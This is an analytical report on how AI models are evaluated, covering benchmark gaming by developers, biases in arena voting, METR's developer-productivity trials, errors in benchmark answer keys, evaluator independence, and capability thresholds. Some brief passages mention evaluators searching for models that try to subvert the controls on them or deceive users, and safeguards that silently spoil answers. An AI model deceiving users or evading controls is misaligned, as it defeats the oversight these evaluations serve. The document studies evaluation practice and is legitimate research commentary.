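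Averaging scores doesn't remove an advantage that a model has on every test. If training on large numbers of benchmark-style questions raises a model's score by five points on each test, its average also rises by five points. Such training is practical because many benchmarks use similar tasks, often maths problems with a short final answer or coding problems graded by automated checks. This kind of preparation seems to explain most of the initial lead of Wang and Heckel's tuned maths models.

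A developer can also combine results from several versions of a model. Suppose three versions each score 70 on a different one of three tests and 60 on the other two. Each version averages about 63. If the developer reports the best result on each test under a single name, the average becomes 70, which no version achieved. LeCun's account suggests that Meta did something like this with Llama 4. An index that took such results from the developer's report would treat scores from different versions as if they came from one model.

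When all developers game a test, they may also distort the trend in scores more than the ranking of models. If they all prepare their models equally hard, the ranking stays about the same. But if they all prepare harder each year, progress from older models to newer ones looks faster than it is.

Training of this sort isn't always gaming, because a model that practises on thousands of programming tasks may become a better programmer. The gain is real if it carries over to tasks the developer didn't expect. Evaluators can check this by adding new tests and comparing each model's result with what the index predicts. With Epoch AI's formula and a slope of 0.1, a model that should get 50% on a new test but gets 35% is performing as if its capability score were about six points lower. One such result could just mean that the model is weak in that subject. A model that falls short on one new test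 after another, while its rivals do as well as predicted, has probably practised too much on the old ones.

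## Do the substitutes measure capability?

A score can mislead even when nobody has gamed it, because it may measure something other than what readers assume. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. An arena rating may be good evidence that people will enjoy talking to a model but poor evidence that it can find a bug.

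### What voters respond to

A vote combines judgments of correctness, length, layout and tone into one preference. In the regression that LMSYS used for style control in 2024, one extra unit of length added about 43 rating points. If voters still favor long answers that much, a model could pass a dozen rivals near the top of a leaderboard without style control just by writing longer answers.

Style control can move a model a dozen places in the rankings, but it probably corrects less for agreeableness. Even with style control, Meta's chat-tuned Llama 4 Maverick ranked far above the version Meta released, and early users seemed to like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Both models differed from their other versions in more than one way, so neither case isolates the effect of flattery, but they are a reason to suspect that voters reward it.

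Confident mistakes are probably a bigger problem, since missed factual errors explained most of the gap between Arena's voters and the experts who checked them. Suppose voters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one. Those who notice the error pick the correct answer, and 60% of those who miss it pick the polished one. The correct answer then wins only if more than one voter in six notices the error. If 80% of those who miss it pick the polished answer, more than three in eight have to notice. Few people could spot a wrong drug dose, though many could spot a mistake about a famous film.

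Careless voting distorts a ranking less than a shared bias does. GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 2 13B by about 250 points when the crowd voted and by 330 to 360 when experts did. Random mistakes shrink a lead without reversing it, but a shared taste for long or flattering answers can put the worse model first.

Ratings also depend on what the voters ask. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B in 97% of battles about Python games and 53% of those about film recommendations. If 90% of voters asked about films and 10% about games, GPT-4 would win 57% of battles and lead by about 50 rating points. With the proportions reversed, it would win 93% and lead by about 440. Even if nobody manipulated the votes, a rating could therefore be far off for a hospital or a law firm, whose users ask different questions.

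Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical queries, rather than performance in long tasks that have real consequences. They also think human-level general AI is mathematically impossible, but this criticism doesn't depend on that view. Their evidence is weak because they rely on the findings of Singh and colleagues about private testing and unequal access to data, which show how developers can exploit the arena but reveal little about what honest votes measure. The errors that voters missed are better evidence for the criticism.

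Replacing the voters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. As Landgrebe and Smith note, researchers have found that AI judges also favour long answers, and that citations and formatting sway them even when the content is no more correct.

The best argument for voting is that usefulness to users is worth measuring in its own right. If someone asks for a wedding speech or a simple explanation of inflation, their reaction to the answer is most of what matters. But visitors usually vote before they have used the answer. They judge a recipe before cooking it and a business plan before trying it. A vote therefore measures how useful an answer looks, and people can misjudge its usefulness even after finishing the work they wanted it for.

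### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

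Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

The slowdown was measured with models that are now long out of date, and the estimate was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in. The researchers' estimate relied on task times reported by those same developers. The developers misjudged how their time with AI compared with their time without it, since nobody does the same task both ways.

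This is a reason to doubt people who say that a model has doubled their output. It is a weaker reason to doubt vibe-testers who give two models the same task, because they can see both results.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considered the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up.

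The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

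Held-back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three-fifths of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 14%. METR therefore thought its estimates were likely too low, and that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier.

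The developers' forecasts were still somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain. The developers may have been better at guessing which tasks AI would help with than how much it would help.

The wording of the question also matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but on three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI. The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly build things they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as an elaborate dashboard. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because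 they knew about the first trial.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design measures the improvement from one model to another, which is closer to what a vibe-tester wants to know, but the study was a pilot with a single task.

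### Wrong answers in the answer key

A test with an answer key doesn't rely on users' impressions, but its scores are reliable only if the key is right. Secrecy can't ensure that, as the problems with Humanity's Last Exam, a mostly public test, show. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised this set of 2,500 expert-level questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues first described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers built it because the best models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU.

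FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, which was possible only because it could read the exam.

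In response, the organisers ran their own check and revised their paper. They put the error rate at 18%, though a stricter way of counting experts' disagreements raised it to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much expert disagreement makes an answer wrong, which is hard to settle for questions at the edge of what experts know.

The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which probably made errors more common, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key. Suppose also that models miss 95% of those, because they rarely make the same mistake as the question's author, and 20% of the sound questions. Then 20% of the remaining questions have a wrong key, four times the original share.

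These errors also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If 29% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 71%. If 18% are wrong, it scores 82%. At the 29% error rate, two models that answer 80% and 60% of the questions correctly would score about 57% and 43%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. A model that scored well above the limit would have to be matching the key's mistakes, which could be a sign of contamination.

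A test with a perfect answer key can still be irrelevant to a user's work. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and The Conversation (2026) argues that the exam is almost no help to people in writing, project management or customer service who are choosing a model. A model that improves by 20 points only in mathematics gains about eight points overall, but a customer service manager would see no benefit.

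### Getting easy questions right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

The team first collected social media posts that made fun of new models' elementary mistakes. It then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was simple, that it needed only common sense or perception, and that a wrong answer would look absurd. The final test has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants.

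This selection rule could have let in wrong answers, as it probably did in Humanity's Last Exam. But the team also had four people answer each original question, and kept only questions that at least three of them answered correctly, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). This is a good check for easy questions, but it would be much harder to find four people who could independently answer a question about an obscure chemical reaction.

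The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models did this for an average of 86% of families. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

If mistakes happened independently, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. A user whose work involves counting objects in photographs may see them often, while a user who asks about other things may hardly ever see one. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. These visual errors included misjudged positions,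 directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

The strict rule also separates models that the lenient one can't. Under the lenient rule, 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100%. Under the strict rule, they ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, but they could also require models to get the easier ones right more often.

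The result doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models, and Faisal gives no figure for how often a person gets all 16 answers right. The questions were also ones at least one model had gotten wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of how reliable the models are on everyday requests in general.

### Best and worst performance

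Claims about AI often leave out whether they describe a model's best performance or its usual one. The following shares are based on the results in *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents use satellite images to work out how land has changed. Each model answered the same 226 questions three times:

| Model | Right at least once | Average of single runs | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
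| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 40% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash have the same average, so an ordinary benchmark score would not distinguish them. DeepSeek Flash is better for someone who can run it several times and recognise a correct answer, while GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who will rely on whatever answer it gives.

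One success in several tries is good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it couldn't have guessed the answer. On a counting question with four plausible answers, a model that picks at random has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries, but only a 0.4% chance of being right all four times. The perfect scores under the lenient rule in Humanity's First Exam may therefore include some luck, especially on counting questions.

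They also may not carry over to other easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, and the best of eight models got only 65.6% right with three tries at each. On the counting questions, the best model got 27.5%. The two tests used different sets of models, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but questions that are easy for people clearly vary widely in difficulty for AI.

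Worst-case performance matters most when nobody checks the work. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can still fail most tasks with many steps. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, a model with 98% accuracy per step is more likely than not to fail a 35-step task, and a model with 96% accuracy is more likely than not to fail a 17-step task. An agent that tests its work and corrects its mistakes can do much better, so per-step accuracy is a poor guide to how long a task it can finish.

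### The same models on different measures

The measures agree best when models are far apart. Voters and experts both put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of Llama 2 13B, and GPT-6 Luna was far behind the other four models in the *EarthRecord* results no matter how one counts successes.

The substitutes often rank the top models differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text board in November 2026, but in Humanity's First Exam it passed the strict rule on 80.5% of families, against 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With 136 families, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two results are compatible because Arena's text board ranks chat answers by preference, while 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image, and most of the errors were visual.

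The results for programming conflict more seriously. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but they used artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed experts down on large projects they already knew well, even though the models did impressively on coding benchmarks. The benchmark scores could still be right, because solving a self-contained problem is a different ability from helping an expert with a million lines of familiar code.

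The reverse can also happen. Claude Fable 5.2 passed the strict rule on only 73.7% of families in Humanity's First Exam, yet the earlier Fable 5 nearly halved the time people needed in METR's pilot. A team would learn more from the pilot if it wants to speed up its training code, but more from the exam if it wants to count stock from photographs.

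## Who pays the evaluators and controls their access?

A developer with influence over an evaluator can affect a score without changing the model. Capture occurs when an evaluator's methods or findings shift towards the interests of those it evaluates. Money is the most obvious route, but a developer can also control which models and records an evaluator sees or what it may publish. Evaluators may also share friends and opinions with the people they judge. Most documented cases show that an evaluator had a motive for bias, but very few show that its results were biased.

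### Money

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

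Epoch said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch then set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive, and began stating publicly what OpenAI could see.

A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model solves half of those problems and half of 250 others, the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points, so OpenAI's access would have to raise the model's score by about 15 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance.

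In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%, far below OpenAI's own score. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI was its funder, which is some evidence that it hadn't been bought. But OpenAI did gain a private test for measuring its own progress, which its rivals lacked.

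Scale AI has a more lasting conflict of interest, since it ranks models and sells training data to the companies that build them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, found OpenAI and Cohere listed among its customers. They also worried that a data seller's experts might prefer models that had learned from them, even if everyone acted in good faith.

They simulated this with two imaginary data companies, using GPT-4o as one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other's. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 39.1% when Claude was. In rating points, it led the other copy by 7 with GPT-4o as judge and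 trailed by 81 with Claude.

The gap between the judges is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But neither judge was neutral, so we can't tell how biased each one was. Each pupil learned from a single teacher, whereas a real developer mixes data from many sources. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in Scale's actual rankings.

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Google and OpenAI reportedly began to withdraw their business within days. Scale therefore has a reason to favour Meta's models, though there is no documented case of it doing so. Outsiders can't check its scores on secret questions.

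Arena also has financial ties to AI developers. In May 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. Andreessen Horowitz also holds stakes in AI developers. In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to developers, including those it ranks.

The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues documented dates from when Arena was still mainly a university project with nothing to sell, so paying customers can't explain it. Arena already let developers test many private versions then, and it now has a financial reason to continue.

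### Access that can change a result

In June 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that undisclosed safeguards in Claude Fable 5 left evaluators unable to tell whether the model had failed a task or been blocked. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows that by 11 June, two days after publication, the company had changed how its safeguards on "frontier LLM development" (work on building leading language models) behaved and rewritten its description of them.

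Suppose an evaluator sets 100 research tasks and the model can do 60% of them. If a safeguard silently spoils the answers to 25 typical tasks, the model completes 45 of the other 75 and scores 45%. An evaluator who could see the blocks would drop those 25 tasks and get 60%. A silent block can therefore bias a result even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The lower score makes the model look less useful, which hurts sales, but also less dangerous, which may help the developer avoid costly precautions.

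More often, evaluators see too little of the models they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers withholding details of their models and demanding results at very short notice. Under these conditions, an evaluator may miss a fault even with no motive to hide it.

Commentators depend on access too. Willison, for example, had GPT-5 for two weeks before its launch in 2025 and told his readers so. Early access lets reviewers publish on launch day, and a developer can deny it to harsh reviewers next time. This gives reviewers a motive to be kind, though it doesn't show that any particular review was too kind. Readers can allow for that motive only if reviewers disclose their early access.

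### Who decides what gets published

The strongest control is a veto over the whole report. OpenAI had this veto over METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had been cut, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said the cuts didn't change METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

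A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 evaluations are unfavourable and developers block half of those. Readers then see 15 unfavourable reports out of 85, or 18% instead of 30%. Evaluators may also soften a report to get it approved, and a softened report is harder to detect than a missing one.

Between February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

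Evaluators can also vouch for text that the public can't read. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise soon after. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six staff members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require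 them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

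Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would need OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

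Transluce has six weeks, starting in December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

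| Developer and evaluator | What the developer controls | What protects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, 2025 | Approval of the whole report | METR disclosed the review |
| Four developers and METR, early 2026 | Approval of non-public facts | METR says whether redactions mattered |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Redaction of certain sensitive findings | No veto over conclusions |
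| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information; confirmation of staff remarks | No redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Transluce can list refused requests and say how limits affected its conclusions |

Evaluators' rights to publish clearly improved over this period, but their right to investigate inside OpenAI didn't improve as much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive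 conversation, which could easily discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Developers also want time to respond before a report comes out. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model tends to deceive its users, who would be better off knowing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* draws roughly this distinction, reserving the usual early warning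 to developers mostly for security flaws with a specific fix.

None of these terms proves that a developer has suppressed an important result. METR's November report on AI speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, which is some evidence that an embedded evaluator can publish findings that are awkward for the developer.

### Evaluators and developers who know each other

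METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under that standard. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

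These ties are a reason for concern, but they aren't evidence that METR has been lenient with anyone. METR's first trial with software developers found that AI slowed them down, a result that AI companies are unlikely to have wanted. It is also unclear in which direction a shared outlook would bias the findings. Evaluators who worry about AI catastrophes may be too ready to believe that a model is powerful, and a company might welcome such a finding as publicity or dislike it because it leads to stricter rules.

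Shared views may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more common harms. A draft bill from Anthropic, for example, would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could test honestly for that risk and never examine whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

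### Open procedures and secret questions

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, try to put secrecy, openness and independence into one economic model. They write a model's score as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the leading models. If B falls by half, the random error in each score doubles.

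A question adds most to B when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, and it adds less if developers have seen it or trained for its format. As models improve, a fixed benchmark therefore wears out, and replacing it costs more each time because fewer experts can write hard enough questions. B changes from one period to the next as follows:

next B = (1 − δ)B + A

The rate of wear, δ, rises as models improve and more of the questions become public. Renewal, A, rises with money, access to experts and accountability. Accountability depends on independence from the companies under test and on open procedures, which include publishing the methods, the evaluators' credentials and the checks for contamination.

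If δ and A stay constant, B settles at A/δ. Suppose a benchmark with secret questions loses 20% of its validity and gains 20 points from renewal each year. It would settle at 100. If publishing the questions doubled the loss to 40%, it would settle at 50, with twice the random error. If the questions stayed secret and better oversight raised renewal to 30 points, it would settle at 150. The model therefore supports much the same approach as Truong and colleagues, who favour private content and a public design.

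Companies spend too little on good benchmarks because they capture only part of the value. Suppose the first million dollars spent on a benchmark is worth $5 million to everyone who relies on it, the second $3 million and the third $1.5 million, with little to gain after that. All three are worth spending for society as a whole. But a company that captures only 30% of the value would earn $1.5 million from the first million and $0.9 million from the second, so it would stop after the first.

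In the model, capture means that a developer influences how much each question counts. The developer gains more from this influence when scores affect its sales or regulation, and when the evaluator is easier to sway. An evaluator can produce the same effect without openly changing any weights by choosing which subjects to include and when to retire a test.

The main conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing questions increases wear and has no benefit. But outsiders found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the questions. If publication also increased renewal by exposing such errors, the best policy would depend on which effect was larger. The first formula also implies that raising B reduces random error but not the bias ξ, so a captured benchmark could give very precise scores that are all biased in the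 same direction.

The evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Among more than 1,000 professionals on its platform, the pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This would fit a shortage of people who can write hard questions, but micro1 has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

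### What could make evaluators more independent

Recusal is the simplest remedy for conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. Anthropic's criteria also exclude evaluators with shares in the company, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a rule about shares doesn't cover housemates, former colleagues or a shared office. A stricter rule would cover these ties, but it would shrink a pool of qualified evaluators that is already small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff.

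Kalkar and colleagues also propose banning evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They take this rule from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the firms they audit. Applied strictly, this rule would require Scale to choose between ranking developers and selling them data.

Goodfire would be harder to call independent. It studies the inner workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent evaluation of them.

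Accreditation would let an outside body decide who is qualified and withdraw that status after poor work. Several American states have started on this, although their laws differ in what they require:

- California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official status, but doesn't require developers to hire one.
- Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations.
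- Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits of catastrophic risks from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them.

Accrediting AI evaluators is difficult because nobody has yet settled what a competent one must know or which methods are valid. An accreditor might also have to recruit from the same small circle as the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing practice cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work so that they can't tell which is which. If an evaluator missed planted faults more often when it thought they came from a client's model, the accreditor would have evidence of bias.

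The most promising way to pay evaluators is through a pooled fund. When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please it to get the next contract. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues propose charging every developer a compulsory fee and having a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. The US body that oversees company auditors already collects compulsory fees, though it doesn't assign an auditor to each company.

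The fee has to be compulsory to work. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on its platforms, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Taxpayers could pay instead, as they partly do for the Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research group funded by the US government and carmakers. But a government can cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues work at organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they may benefit from a compulsory fund, though that doesn't invalidate the case for one.

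A fund wouldn't be enough by itself, because developers could still control access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Independent evaluators would need a legal right to see relevant records. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator whose rulings on access would bind both sides. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

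Shared outlook is the hardest problem to regulate, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that detecting political or ideological conflicts needs more research. One partial check would be to give the same evidence to two teams with different backgrounds, such as AI safety researchers and safety engineers from another industry. If they reached different conclusions, readers would at least know that the result depended on who did the evaluation.

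## What a safety threshold needs from a measurement

Someone choosing between AI models only needs to know which works best, but a developer deciding whether a model needs special safeguards has to know whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a person with little training make a weapon. Developers' policies and some laws set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require action such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

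Most of the substitutes for benchmarks became popular for choosing the best model, and they suit thresholds less well. A threshold requires a measurement of a model's level of ability, which a ranking doesn't provide. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer has to show that an ability is missing, which is harder than showing that it exists. The developer may also want a low score on a safety test, even if it wants high scores for its advertising.

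### Ranks don't give a level

Arena's formula uses only the gap between two ratings. If every model gained 200 points, the predictions would stay the same, so a rating of 1,527 means nothing by itself. If every model on the board learned to design weapons on the same day, the ratings might not change.

Ordinary benchmark scores have a milder version of this problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no good scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, the way one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. A rise from 60% to 70% could be a small step in real ability or a huge one. Buyers can tolerate this because the better model still usually scores higher. It is a bigger problem for a developer close to a threshold, who needs to know how much more the model can improve before reaching it.

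Epoch AI's index comes closer to giving a level because it places models and benchmarks on one scale, but no point on that scale corresponds to being able to replace a weapons specialist.

Evaluators often try to estimate a model's level of capability by comparing it with people. According to the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026, experts averaged 22% on a set of virology questions with images, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Outscoring experts on these questions doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Anthropic concluded only that this and its other results suggest the model "may cross" the lower of its two biology thresholds.

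### Ruling out an ability

A model that passes a hard test has shown that it can do what the test requires. A failed test is good evidence of inability only if a dangerous model would probably have passed.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 5% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1%. Now suppose models have improved so much that even those without the ability pass 85% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only to about 10.5%, and a fail lowers it only to about 7%. The test can no longer rule the ability out, although nothing is wrong with its questions.

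Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5.1. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 level the company considers notable. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

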